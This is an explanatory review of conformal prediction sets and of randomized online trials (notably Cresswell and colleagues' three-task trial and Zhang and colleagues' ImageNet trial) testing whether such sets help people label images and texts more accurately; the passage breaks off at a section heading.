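# Do sets of candidate answers from a model make people more accurate, and who gains? Evidence from randomized trials

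## What prediction sets are and how a trial measures their effect on people

A machine-learning model that classifies photographs, texts or patients can give one answer for each case, or it can give a prediction set, which is a list of the answers it rates as plausible. The set may hold one label or many. Hospitals and companies often want a person to make the final choice, and a prediction set is one way to give that person the model's output. A small number of experiments, most with paid online participants, have tested whether people choose more accurately with such a set than without one.

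*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which people saw photographs of household objects, taken from deliberately awkward viewpoints, for 0.22 seconds each. They then named the object by picking one of 20 labels, such as "candle", "bottle opener" or "bandage". If a model has already classified the same photograph, the screen could show its single best label, its three best labels every time, or a list that varies in length, with one label when the model is confident and several when it is not.

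### From scores to sets

All of these displays are built from the model's scores. For each photograph x, the model gives every label y a score f(x)_y between 0 and 1, and the scores for one photograph add up to 1. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) advises against taking these scores at face value, for example by reading "candle 0.90" as a 90% chance that the object is a candle. A model can fit its training data too closely and then give high scores to wrong answers on new data. Even when the scores are unreliable as probabilities, the order in which they rank the labels may still be informative.

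A top-k set uses only that order and always holds the k labels with the highest scores. In the household-object task, the model's first label was correct for 83.3% of the test photographs, and its first three labels included the correct one for 95.0%. That 95.0% is the coverage of the top-3 set, the share of cases in which the set contains the correct label. The designer of a top-k display picks k and then finds out what coverage it gives. A clear photograph of a sandal and an unrecognisable blur both get three labels, so the length of the list doesn't indicate how hard the photograph is to identify.

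With conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s on, the designer instead fixes the coverage and lets the set size vary. The method works with any classifier. Besides the trained model, it needs calibration data, which are n cases with known correct labels that were not used to train the model. The simplest version has four steps.

1. Choose a tolerable error rate α. With α = 0.2, the aim is 80% coverage.
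2. For each calibration photograph, take the score that the model gave to the *correct* label and subtract it from 1. The result, s = 1 − f(x)_y, is small when the model rated the correct label highly and close to 1 when it went badly wrong.
3. Sort the n values of s and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q. (The brackets mean "round up to a whole number".)
4. For a new photograph, put into the set every label for which 1 − f(x)_y is at most q. This is the same as keeping every label with a score of at least 1 − q.

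In an invented example, nine calibration photographs have sorted s values of 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.92. With α = 0.2, (9+1) × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest value, 0.70, and the set includes any label with a score of at least 0.30. With the stricter α = 0.1, the threshold is the ninth value, 0.92, and the set includes any label with a score of at least 0.08.

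| New photograph | Model's scores | Set at α = 0.2 | Set at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | sandal 0.91, belt 0.04, all others lower | sandal | sandal |
| Ambiguous | bottle 0.38, candle 0.33, battery 0.17, all others 0.03 or less | bottle, candle | bottle, candle, battery |

The clear photograph gets a singleton, a set with exactly one label, at both settings. The ambiguous photograph gets two labels at the first setting and three at the second. At α = 0.05, the formula requires the tenth smallest of nine values, which does not exist, so the threshold becomes infinite and every set contains all 20 labels. These sets always include the correct label, but they are useless because nine cases are too few to narrow the list while guaranteeing 95% coverage.

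The experiments with people mostly use a refined version. The simple score can produce an empty set (four labels at 0.25 each would all miss the 0.30 cut-off), and Angelopoulos and Bates point out that it tends to cover hard groups of cases too rarely and easy ones too often. Cresswell and colleagues therefore used Regularized Adaptive Prediction Sets, or RAPS. RAPS uses the same calibration step, but it adds up the scores from the top label downwards and penalises labels far down the ranking, which keeps the lists short.

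### What the coverage guarantee covers

The threshold works because of how the values of s rank. Suppose the nine calibration photographs and one new photograph all come from the same source. We cannot compute the new photograph's s without knowing its correct label, but it is equally likely to hold any of the ten places when the ten values are ranked from smallest to largest. It therefore has an 8/10 probability of being among the eight smallest. In that case, it is no larger than the eighth smallest calibration value, which is the threshold, so the set contains the correct label.

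The guarantee holds even for a poor model, though its sets will be large. It does require exchangeability, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes informally as the condition that the cases are equally likely to appear in any order. In practice, the new cases have to resemble the calibration cases. If the calibration photographs were taken in a well-lit studio and the new ones were taken on a phone in the rain, the new ones are out-of-distribution and the guaranteed 80% may not hold.

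Even with exchangeable cases, the 80% is an average over several things, including the possible sets of calibration data. A different batch of nine photographs would have given a different threshold and a different true coverage. By a formula that Angelopoulos and Bates reproduce, that coverage has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points in the example above, so an unlucky batch could easily produce a system that covers only 65% of cases. They suggest that about 1,000 calibration cases are enough for most purposes. With 1,000 cases and a 90% target, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

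The guarantee also averages over the people or objects the cases belong to. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population with 90% of its members in group A and 10% in group B. Sets that always contain the correct label for group A and never for group B have 90% coverage, which meets a 90% guarantee. A designer can calibrate each group separately, but this needs more data, and later experiments found that it has other consequences. Guaranteeing coverage for each individual case requires assumptions about how the data arise.

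Readers often mistake the coverage rate, which is an average over many cases, for the probability that a particular set contains the correct answer. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, found applied papers that describe conformal sets as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty, and they compare this mistake to the common misreading of a 95% confidence interval. Similarly, a person who is told that coverage is 90% and sees a set with only one label may conclude that the label is at least 90% likely to be correct. But single-label sets can be correct less than 90% of the time if larger sets contain the correct answer often enough to bring the average up to 90%.

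### From a set to a decision

When a set contains two or more labels, the person must still pick one, and the set alone doesn't show which is more credible. In their trial, Cresswell and colleagues showed participants the labels and the stated coverage but withheld the model's scores and ranking.

Hullman and colleagues describe several ways a person might use a prediction set, which can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a doctor initially gives diagnosis A a probability of 1/2, B 1/3 and C 1/6, and the model's set, at 95% coverage, is {B, C}. A doctor who uses the set to check a prior opinion might lower A to 5% and divide the rest in the old proportions, about 63% for B and 32% for C. Another might treat the set as the complete list of options and regard B and C as equally likely. A cautious doctor would choose the treatment whose worst outcome across B and C is least bad, which could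 mean acting on C. Hullman and colleagues conclude that no single procedure is correct for a person who wants the best result on average, because the set does not contain the information such a procedure would need.

Theorists have begun to treat this step as a separate problem. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) takes coverage as given and derives the decision rule that minimises the worst-case expected loss consistent with it. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), a gap remains between progress on the methods and their practical impact, arguably because a prediction is almost never the end goal. These results concern ideal decision makers, and only an experiment can show how an online participant or a tired doctor handles a set of two labels.

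A prediction set could plausibly help people in two ways. First, it lists alternatives, so a hurried doctor may recognise a condition they would not have thought of, and may anchor less on a single suggestion. Second, if the set's size varies, it indicates uncertainty, so the person can accept a single label quickly and concentrate on a photograph that comes with four. A top-k set can help only in the first way, because its size is fixed.

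Prediction sets also carry risks. A long list takes time and effort to read, and labels that do not apply can distract. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, warn that the coverage requirement can produce large sets for cases that are difficult for the model, and that these may overload the reader. Worse, the set may omit the correct label. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, study systems that require the person to answer from the set. Someone who would have correctly said "candle" will then be wrong if "candle" is not in the set. People who may answer freely can still give the correct label, but those who trust the set may abandon a correct first guess. Reducing one of these risks increases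 the other, because a lower α leaves out the correct label less often but makes the sets longer.

The computer scientist Ben Recht doubts that prediction sets are worth using. He has argued that average coverage is often not what a decision maker needs, and that acting on a prediction can change the data and so break exchangeability. He also argues that where a doctor can revise a treatment later, a single prediction followed by correction does nearly as well. Jessica Hullman (2024), in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?*, accepts these limitations but not his conclusion. She argues that seeing a set may change which diagnoses a doctor considers, and that judging a display of uncertainty requires looking at how people use it. Hullman's position seems better here, mainly because it turns the dispute into something researchers can measure.

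### How a trial measures the effect

As in a drug trial, researchers randomly assign participants to different versions of the task, called arms. In the control arm people often work without any help, while in the other arms they do the same task with some kind of set on the screen. Random assignment matters because people differ in eyesight, patience and knowledge. If participants could choose whether to see the sets, the careful ones might all choose the same way, and their care would look like an effect of the sets. Random assignment evens out such differences as the groups grow, and a remaining gap in accuracy larger than chance would explain is due to what the screen showed. What a trial can establish depends on which arms it compares. Zhang and colleagues, for example, divided 600 people among four arms: no predictions, the top label, the top ten labels, and a conformal set.

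Researchers need to choose the cases as carefully as the participants. Cresswell and colleagues object that an earlier experiment by Babbar, Bhatt and Weller used hand-picked images, favouring some in which the model's top label was wrong. Hand-picked images do not resemble the calibration data, so the stated coverage does not apply to them. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, each participant saw a random sample of the test photographs.

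The usual outcome is accuracy, the fraction of cases that a participant answers correctly. Cresswell and colleagues count each participant's accuracy as one observation. If 50 people in an arm label 100 photographs each, the arm has 50 observations, not 5,000. One person's answers all depend on that person's skill, so treating them as independent would make the result look far more certain than it is. The researchers then compare the average accuracy of two arms. A significance test gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the sets made no difference. An effect size relates the gap to the spread among participants. A common one, Cohen's d, is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical standard deviation within an arm. If the control group averaged 80% and the group with sets 85%, with a standard deviation of 10 points in each, d would be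 0.5, by convention a medium effect.

Accuracy is only a rough measure of how good a decision is. Hullman and colleagues describe a doctor who diagnoses melanoma from features that most often indicate it, but the patient turns out to have psoriasis. A trial that measures accuracy would count this as an error, even though the diagnosis was reasonable given the evidence. It would also count a missed melanoma and a missed psoriasis as equally bad. Neither problem matters much in tasks such as naming household objects, which is one reason to be careful about applying results from those tasks to medicine.

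Then there is the matter of what "better" refers to. A comparison with the control condition shows whether people do better with the set than alone. It does not show whether the person and the model together do better than the model would alone, and for that one has to set the participants' accuracy against the accuracy of the model's top label on the same kind of cases. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call the first result human augmentation and reserve the term human-AI synergy for a combination that beats both partners. They illustrate the difference with two tasks from a single experiment in which people saw ordinary AI predictions:

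| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Help from the AI made people more accurate in both tasks, and the gain was larger for the reviews. But on the reviews, the AI alone was more accurate than people with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the algorithm at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule it.

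Across 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but fell 0.23 short of whichever partner was better alone. An update by the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI and puts the gain at 0.53 and the shortfall at 0.35, although only 171 of its 1,955 effect sizes come with a measurement of the AI alone. Neither analysis is about prediction sets in particular, but they suggest that a decision aid usually makes people more accurate than they are unaided, and that a gain over a model that is already more accurate than the person would be unusual.

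A trial that finds only the first kind of gain can still matter. The model cannot be used alone where the law or a hospital's liability requires a human decision, and a doctor may know things about the patient that a photograph doesn't show. Online participants who label stock images have no such extra knowledge, so it is fair to compare their accuracy with the model's.

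## No help, three labels or a calibrated set: the 2024 three-task trial

An early experiment found that people liked prediction sets, but it was too small to show whether the sets made them more accurate. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, recruited 30 people through Prolific. Everyone saw the same 18 photographs from CIFAR-100, an image collection with 100 categories. With each photograph, 15 people saw the model's single best label and the other 15 saw a conformal set with a coverage target of 90%. Both groups averaged 76% correct (p = 0.999). On a scale from 1 to 10, people shown sets reported more trust in the model (8.00 against 5.87) and rated its predictions more useful (6.94 against 5.43).

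The equal scores don't show that sets make no difference. With 15 people per group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about one standard deviation, and a change in what people see on a screen is unlikely to have so large an effect. The abstract nevertheless states that the sets improved the team's performance over the top label alone, which the accuracy figures don't support. The images were also hand-picked in a way that favoured the sets, yet accuracy still didn't rise. In six of the 18 images, the model's top label was wrong while the set contained the correct one, and the paper describes no image whose set left the correct label out. At 90% coverage, a random draw of 18 images would include about two of those. The study also had no group that worked without help.

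In a second experiment with 60 people, Babbar and colleagues compared ordinary conformal sets with a system that makes no suggestion on some images, which allows it to show shorter sets on the rest. People who used this system were right 76% of the time, against 67% for people with ordinary sets (p = 0.002). Again the researchers had picked the images, including three for which the ordinary set omitted the correct label. One was a photograph of a forest, for which the set was willow tree, snake, ray, crocodile and lizard. On those three images, 93% of the answers from people with ordinary sets were wrong labels taken from the list. This shows that people will sometimes follow a bad list nearly every time, but not how often that would happen in practice, because the three images were chosen to mislead.

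### Design of the larger trial

Cresswell and colleagues, who work for the Canadian bank TD, ran their trial with 450 participants from Prolific. They pre-registered it, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. They departed from the plan in two ways. They replaced one of the three planned datasets, a collection of Twitter posts, while preparing the material because many of the posts were not in English. This change seems harmless. They also compared the arms in pairs with Welch's t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages, instead of the planned analysis of variance, which tests several averages at once. This matters slightly more, because running separate pairwise tests makes it more likely that a significant result will appear by chance.

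The household-object task used photographs from the ObjectNet dataset. In the second task, people read a Reddit comment from the GoEmotions dataset and chose one of ten labels, such as "gratitude" or "annoyance". In the third, they read a Wikipedia sentence from the Few-NERD dataset with one name highlighted, and chose one of 20 types for that name, such as "athlete" or "body of water". All three tasks require fluent English but no special knowledge.

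The emotion task was the hardest, perhaps because more than one label can fit the same comment. In one example screen, the comment is "You're right, it's relatable. Hope everything's OK for you", and the set contains admiration, approval and optimism. Only optimism counts as correct, though a reader could reasonably choose approval.

The trial randomly assigned each person to one of three tasks and one of three arms, with 50 people in each of the nine combinations. The control arm saw no suggestions, the second arm saw top-3 sets, and the third saw conformal sets. Everyone began with 20 practice cases and then labelled either 100 photographs or 50 texts. They chose from the full list of labels, so people with a set could answer outside it. The photographs disappeared after 0.22 seconds, but there was no time limit for answering. Pay averaged £7.80 an hour, including a bonus for correct answers.

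The screen showed the correct label after every answer, both during and after the practice cases, so participants could learn how far to trust the suggestions. Cresswell and colleagues consider this learning desirable because they wanted people to do as well as possible. But a doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out, so the same display may produce worse results in a clinic.

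The feedback may also have offset a flaw in the wording. In the household-object task, participants read "There is a 94% probability the answer is one of", followed by the labels. This could lead people to make the common mistake of reading coverage, which is an average across sets, as the probability for each set. A participant who took the wording literally would have trusted a single label as much as a list of four.

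Of the 600 people who took part in the trial and its follow-ups, 407 were in their twenties and only 28 were 50 or older.

### Giving both kinds of set the same coverage

A conformal set could beat a top-3 set just because it contained the correct label more often. To rule this out, Cresswell and colleagues first measured how often the top-3 sets omitted the correct label in the calibration data. The rate was 6.5% for photographs, 8.5% for comments and 2.1% for names. They then used each task's rate as the error rate α for its conformal sets. Both kinds of set therefore had the same target coverage, and participants in both arms saw the same percentage on the screen.

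The match on the test cases was close but not exact:

| Task | Model's top label correct | Coverage, top-3 sets | Coverage, conformal sets | Average size, conformal sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household objects | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

The conformal sets had slightly lower coverage than the three-label sets in every task, including 2.6 percentage points lower on emotions. If people do better with them, higher coverage can't be the reason. They were also shorter on average, because the model often needed only one label to reach the threshold.

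### Accuracy and speed

Average accuracy was lowest in the control arm and highest with conformal sets in all three tasks. The table gives the p-value and effect size (Cohen's d) for each comparison Cresswell and colleagues had planned.

| Comparison | Household objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: top-3 over control | p = 0.1, d = 0.3 | p < 0.0001, d = 0.8 | p = 0.003, d = 0.6 |
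| Accuracy: conformal over control | p < 0.0001, d = 0.8 | p < 0.0001, d = 1.0 | p < 0.0001, d = 1.0 |
| Accuracy: conformal over top-3 | p = 0.01, d = 0.5 | p = 0.02, d = 0.4 | p = 0.0008, d = 0.7 |
| Time: top-3 against control | p = 0.6, d = 0.1 | p = 0.1, d = 0.3 | p = 0.3, d = 0.2 |
| Time: conformal against control | p = 0.07, d = 0.4 | p = 0.3, d = 0.2 | p < 0.0001, d = 0.9 |
| Time: conformal against top-3 | p = 0.2, d = 0.2 | p = 0.5, d = 0.1 | p < 0.0001, d = 0.9 |

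In the emotion task, people with conformal sets labelled 59.1% of the comments correctly, compared with 55.4% for people with top-3 sets and roughly 48% for people with no help. The paper shows the control group's accuracy only as a bar in a chart, so the 48% is an estimate based on the reported effects.

Every accuracy comparison was statistically significant except the one between top-3 sets and no help on household objects. People with the sets did slightly better, but a trial of this size would miss a true effect of 0.3 more often than it would detect one, so top-3 sets may have a small benefit on this task or none. Unaided participants already named more than 83% of the objects correctly, which left limited room for improvement.

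The accuracy tests were one-sided, so they counted only differences in the predicted direction, which halves the p-value when the prediction is right. If the p-values are doubled, conformal sets are still significantly ahead of top-3 sets in each task, although the emotion result becomes marginal, at about 0.04. The p-values were also not corrected for the number of tests. That would be a serious worry with only one task, but the arms came out in the same order in three separate groups of 150 people, which is hard to explain by luck.

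The effect on speed varied by task. People with conformal sets were clearly faster at classifying names, by nearly one standard deviation. They also had the lowest average time on household objects, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The control arm was fastest on emotions. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that a set shortens the search for an answer but takes time to read, and that these effects can cancel out.

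### Why single labels matter most

The trial suggests that sets of varying size help most with easy cases, even though the extra labels on difficult cases could warn people to be careful. Every photograph or text has a conformal set, including those seen by participants who got no suggestions, so Cresswell and colleagues could sort the cases by set size and compare the three arms on cases of similar difficulty. Accuracy fell as set size rose even in the control arm, so the benefit of the display is the gap in accuracy between arms at the same set size. In all three tasks, that gap was largest where the conformal set contained only one label.

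If the model assigns a probability near 100% to "sandal" for a photograph, participants in the conformal arm see only that label and can accept it. Participants in the top-3 arm also see two labels with very low probabilities, and after a 0.22-second glimpse of the photograph they may not know which to discard.

The top-3 arm was also at a disadvantage because its participants never learned which label the model ranked first. Suggestions appeared in the order of the full label list, so only a singleton identified the top-ranked label. Some of the advantage of conformal sets may therefore come from showing that label, and a ranked list of three might have closed part of the gap. The trial also had no arm that showed only the top label, so we can't tell whether a singleton works better than an ordinary one-label suggestion.

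Two follow-ups with 150 new participants fit the idea that singletons matter most. In the first, Cresswell and colleagues kept the emotion model and the coverage target but tuned the conformal method less well, which raised the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77. Accuracy was 56.9%, against 59.1% with the shorter sets. People did about as well with sets of a given size under either setting, but the poorly tuned method produced fewer singletons.

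This lowers average accuracy even if people are no worse at using either kind of set. For example, if people are right on 75% of comments with one label and 50% of comments with three, then moving one in ten of all comments from one label to three would lower overall accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

The 2.2-point drop is weak evidence on its own. Given the reported standard errors, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five. The researchers didn't pre-register the follow-ups and don't claim that their results are significant. They also recruited these participants after the main trial, so the comparison with the original arms isn't randomized.

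The second follow-up replaced the household-object model with a weaker one, whose top label was correct for 61.1% of the photographs. Its top-3 sets had about 80% coverage, and the researchers again matched the conformal sets to that figure. They then compared four groups, one for each combination of model and set type. All four averaged between about 85% and 89% correct. Moving from the weak to the strong model helped people with conformal sets much more than people with top-3 sets, although coverage rose by a similar amount for both. The stronger model produced many more singletons among the conformal sets, whereas people with top-3 sets had to choose among three labels with either model.

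### How closely people followed the sets

People with the weaker model's sets were right at least 85% of the time, although the sets contained the correct label for only about 80% of the photographs. They must have rejected some of the sets that lacked the correct label and found the answer themselves. This contrasts sharply with the results for the three misleading images used by Babbar and colleagues, but the model had failed badly on those images, and their participants weren't told the correct answer after each attempt.

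In the main trial, Cresswell and colleagues also measured the adoption rate, the share of a person's answers that come from the set shown. With conformal sets it was close to the coverage stated on the screen:

| Task | Stated coverage | Adoption, top-3 sets | Adoption, conformal sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household objects | 94% | 97% | 95% |
| Emotions | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Names | 98% | 99% | 99% |

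The researchers suggest that sets of varying size may make it clearer when a set deserves trust. That is possible, but these results are weak evidence for it. The two arms differ by at most two points. On emotions, the top-3 sets contained the correct label 94% of the time, so an adoption rate of 94% isn't excessive. A list of three labels will also include a person's own guess more often than a shorter list, even if the person ignores the list.

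The adoption rate doesn't measure how much the suggestions influenced people. Someone who ignored the suggestions and answered every question correctly would have an adoption rate equal to the coverage. To learn how often a set changes people's minds, a researcher would need their answers to the same case before and after they see the set.

### Shorter sets or a signal of uncertainty

Cresswell and colleagues attribute the advantage over top-3 sets to two properties of conformal sets: they are shorter on average, and their length indicates how uncertain the model is. Matching the coverage rules out a difference in coverage as the explanation, but it can't separate the effects of these two properties. People would benefit from seeing fewer wrong labels even if they never noticed that the length varied, but they would have to respond to the length to benefit from it as a signal of uncertainty.

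This kind of comparison can't easily separate the two. At a fixed coverage, a method uses fewer labels overall by giving few to easy cases and more to hard ones. Fixed-length sets as short as the conformal ones would have one or two labels, and their coverage would be lower. A later experiment came closer to isolating the effect of length by varying the size of the set shown with the same image.

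The gain was concentrated on sets with a single label, but this also doesn't show whether the shorter list or the signal of confidence helped, because a single label is both the shortest possible list and the strongest signal of confidence. The trial does show that calibrated sets as a whole beat a fixed list of three unranked labels, which may be all that matters to someone choosing between those two displays.

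### Compared with the model alone

On household objects, people were more accurate than the model in every arm, even without help. Conformal sets raised their accuracy further, so the result counts as human-AI synergy, the rarer kind of success. In the other two tasks, the model's top label was correct more often than people's answers were in any arm. On emotions, the model alone scored 67.2%, eight points above people with conformal sets. Cresswell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

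The difference between the tasks may be partly due to how the models were trained. The two text models were trained on thousands of examples from the same datasets as the test items, labeled in the same way. They could learn the annotators' habits, such as when a kind remark counts as optimism and when it counts as approval. Participants had 20 practice comments and the feedback to learn from. The photograph model was not trained on ObjectNet and relied on what it had learned from other images. Some of the model's lead on emotions may therefore reflect skill at predicting annotators' labels rather than a better understanding of the comments.

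Even so, the model's first choice alone would have scored higher than the participants did on the two text tasks. Participants could not follow that choice themselves when a set held several labels.

### Categories in which the sets did harm

The overall gain on household objects was uneven across the 20 categories. The model's accuracy varied more between categories than that of people without help, with a standard deviation of 13.4 percentage points compared with 7.8. The model was poor at recognising bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and cellphones, and people with conformal sets tended to do worse on these objects than people who saw no suggestions. In several categories where the model was more accurate than people, including backpacks, candles and sandals, people with conformal sets did better than either the model or people without help. Cresswell and colleagues compare this to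 averaging several models, where one model's strengths can make up for another's weaknesses.

Coverage can be 94% over all photographs and still be much lower for batteries. If the model gives a high probability to a wrong label for a battery, the participant sees only that label, with a stated probability of 94%, and may give up a correct first impression. The display would then do the most damage when the model is wrong, even though it also helps most when the model is right. This explanation is plausible, but checking it would require coverage by category, which the paper doesn't report.

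The figures for single categories are also less certain than the overall result. Each rests on about 250 answers per arm, so differences of a few points may be noise, and the researchers ran no significance tests on them. A keynote talk by Cresswell (2025), in *Conformal Prediction*, presents the pattern across categories as a fairness concern and describes a follow-up trial that tested whether the gain from sets depends on the age or gender of the people being classified.

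## One label, ten labels or a calibrated set among 1,000 categories

In the household-object task, people chose from 20 labels, and the conformal sets held fewer than two on average. Sets can grow much larger when a model has to choose among hundreds of categories, or when the photographs are worse than the ones it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues combined both conditions. Their participants chose from 1,000 labels, and three quarters of the photographs had been heavily blurred or covered with artificial snow or frost. A typical set held about 34 labels, calculated from the paper's group averages.

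### The task and the four displays

The 600 participants came from Prolific, lived in the United States and spoke English as their first language. The researchers excluded one person from the control arm under a rule they had set in advance, leaving 599. Each person labelled 16 photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection, for $4 plus $0.25 per correct answer. The screen showed their running earnings, so they could tell whether an answer had been right, but not what the right answer was.

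The four arms of 150 people differed in what appeared beside the photograph:

- nothing, in the control arm;
- the model's top label with its score;
- the model's ten highest labels with their scores;
- a conformal set with a coverage target of 95%, ranked from the most to the least likely label but without scores.

Everyone could also find a label by typing a word and picking from the matches, or by browsing a tree of categories adapted from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by meaning. People who were shown suggestions could click on one to see related labels. Pointing at a label brought up an example photograph.

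The control group therefore had to recognise the object and find its official category name. Someone who recognises a family car must still work out that the category is "minivan". A list of suggestions can help with the name even if it doesn't help the person recognise the object, so part of any gain over the control group may come from help with vocabulary.

For the pre-registered analysis, Zhang and colleagues used a Bayesian mixed model to estimate the probability of a correct answer for each display and type of photograph. The model accounts for differences between participants in skill and in how fast they improve over the 16 trials. Each estimate has a 95% interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model is right. The researchers departed from their plan only by loosening the priors, the model's starting assumptions, because the calculation did not reach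 a stable result with the original ones.

### Eighty photographs in eight groups

The photographs came from a pool of 80, half of them unaltered. For the other half, the researchers tried 15 kinds of corruption and kept the five that lowered the model's accuracy most: defocus blur, zoom blur, glass blur, snow and frost, each at maximum strength. Across 25,000 test photographs, these corruptions cut the accuracy of the model's top label from 82% to between 29% and 52%.

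They then divided both halves into easy and hard photographs. A photograph was easy if the model gave the correct label a score of at least about 0.49. This measures difficulty for the model, which may differ from difficulty for people, and calculating it requires knowing the correct label. Finally, they split each group by whether the photograph's conformal set was smaller or larger than usual for that group. The table shows how many of the ten photographs in each final group had the correct label displayed.

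| Photographs | One label | Ten labels | Conformal set | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, easy, smaller sets | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.6 |
| Unaltered, easy, larger sets | 10 | 10 | 10 | 19.5 |
| Unaltered, hard, smaller sets | 4 | 10 | 9 | 8.0 |
| Unaltered, hard, larger sets | 5 | 9 | 9 | 51.5 |
| Corrupted, easy, smaller sets | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Corrupted, easy, larger sets | 10 | 10 | 10 | 28.1 |
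| Corrupted, hard, smaller sets | 0 | 6 | 9 | 30.1 |
| Corrupted, hard, larger sets | 1 | 2 | 9 | 90.8 |

The "smaller" sets for hard corrupted photographs averaged 30 labels, more than the "larger" sets for easy unaltered ones. One passage of the paper mistakenly gives 2.6 and 19.5 as the set sizes for hard unaltered photographs, but those are the figures for easy ones. The table gives 8.0 and 51.5 for the hard ones, which agrees with the average of about 30 that Jessica Hullman, one of the four researchers, reports in a blog post on the trial.

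### Small differences overall

People were right 41% of the time without help, 63% with one label, 64% with ten labels and 66% with conformal sets. Each display raised accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, and the choice of display made little difference on average.

Even the order of the three displays depends on the mix of photographs:

| Photographs | Unaided | One label | Ten labels | Conformal set | Model alone |
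|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 53% | 74% | 76% | 73% | 73% |
| Corrupted | 38% | 59% | 59% | 63% | 52% |

Conformal sets came last among the displays on unaltered photographs and first on corrupted ones. Each participant saw four unaltered photographs and twelve corrupted ones, so the sets came out ahead overall. On these figures, ten labels would have come out ahead if fewer than about two in five photographs had been corrupted.

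On corrupted photographs, people with any of the displays were more accurate than both the model and unaided people, which meets Vaccaro and colleagues' definition of human-AI synergy. But the comparison with the model somewhat favours people, because half of the photographs were chosen for the low score the model had given the correct label. The model's top label was right for only one of the 20 hard corrupted photographs, so a person could beat it on those by recognising just a few objects. On the easy photographs, people who saw the model's suggestions made some mistakes, although the model was always right.

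### Easy photographs

Easy corrupted photographs allow the cleanest comparison, because all three displays always contained the correct label, so anyone who answered wrongly had passed it over. People were right 89.6% of the time with one label, 85.7% with ten labels, and 79.5% with conformal sets, which held about 17 labels on average. The interval for sets (75.1% to 83.6%) lies entirely below the one for a single label (85.5% to 93.4%).

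Zhang and colleagues mainly blame the mental effort of going through a long list, but they also raise the missing scores as a possible reason. A person who sees one label with a score of 0.95 has a reason to accept it, while a person with a ranked set knows which label came first but not by how much. The trial can't separate the two explanations because it had no arm with scored sets and none with ten unscored labels. The sets might have done better on easy photographs if they had included scores.

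This result seems to conflict with the finding by Cresswell and colleagues that sets help most when they hold a single label. But Zhang and colleagues deliberately included more long sets to study set size, which made single-label sets much rarer than they would be in normal use. Of the 25,000 unaltered test photographs, 56% produced a set with at most one label, and 96% of those sets were correct. A single-label set also shows the same label as the one-label display but leaves out the score, so sets could hardly have beaten that display on such photographs.

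### Hard photographs

The hard photographs are where sets did best:

| Hard photographs | Unaided | One label | Ten labels | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, smaller sets | similar to one label | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Corrupted, smaller sets | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Corrupted, larger sets | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The first row is the most favourable to the idea behind conformal prediction. The sets contained the correct label for one fewer photograph than the ten-label lists and were only slightly shorter on average, yet people were about ten percentage points more accurate with the sets. Varying the length of the list with the model's confidence may have helped. But the intervals overlap (66.5% to 81.3% for sets, 56.4% to 71.7% for ten labels), and each participant saw only one photograph of this kind.

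On the hard unaltered photographs with larger sets, people who saw the sets were right only 52.8% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the longer lists, which may be part of the reason, but the larger sets belonged to different photographs, and unaided people also gave worse answers to those.

The advantage of sets is clearest in the second row, where people with conformal sets were almost twice as accurate as people without help. People given one label did worse than those without help, probably because the label was wrong for all ten photographs and some people accepted it anyway.

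In the third row, people shown sets were only as accurate as unaided people, and those shown either fixed display were much less accurate. The ten-label list left out the correct answer for eight of the ten photographs, and people who saw it were 22 points less accurate than people who saw no predictions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may be better to withhold predictions in such cases. A system would have to recognise these cases, and it can't use their definition of a hard photograph because that requires knowing the correct answer. It could use the set size, which is known in advance, but the second row shows that a list of 30 labels can still be useful, so the cut-off would need testing.

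Unaided people did more than twice as well on the corrupted photographs with larger sets, where the model was more uncertain, as on those with smaller sets. Zhang and colleagues have no firm explanation, and the difference may only reflect which ten photographs were in each group. Their statistical model accounts for differences between participants but not between individual photographs. The intervals therefore show how much the results might change with other people, and the results could change by more with another ten photographs.

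### Did the sets win because they contained the answer more often?

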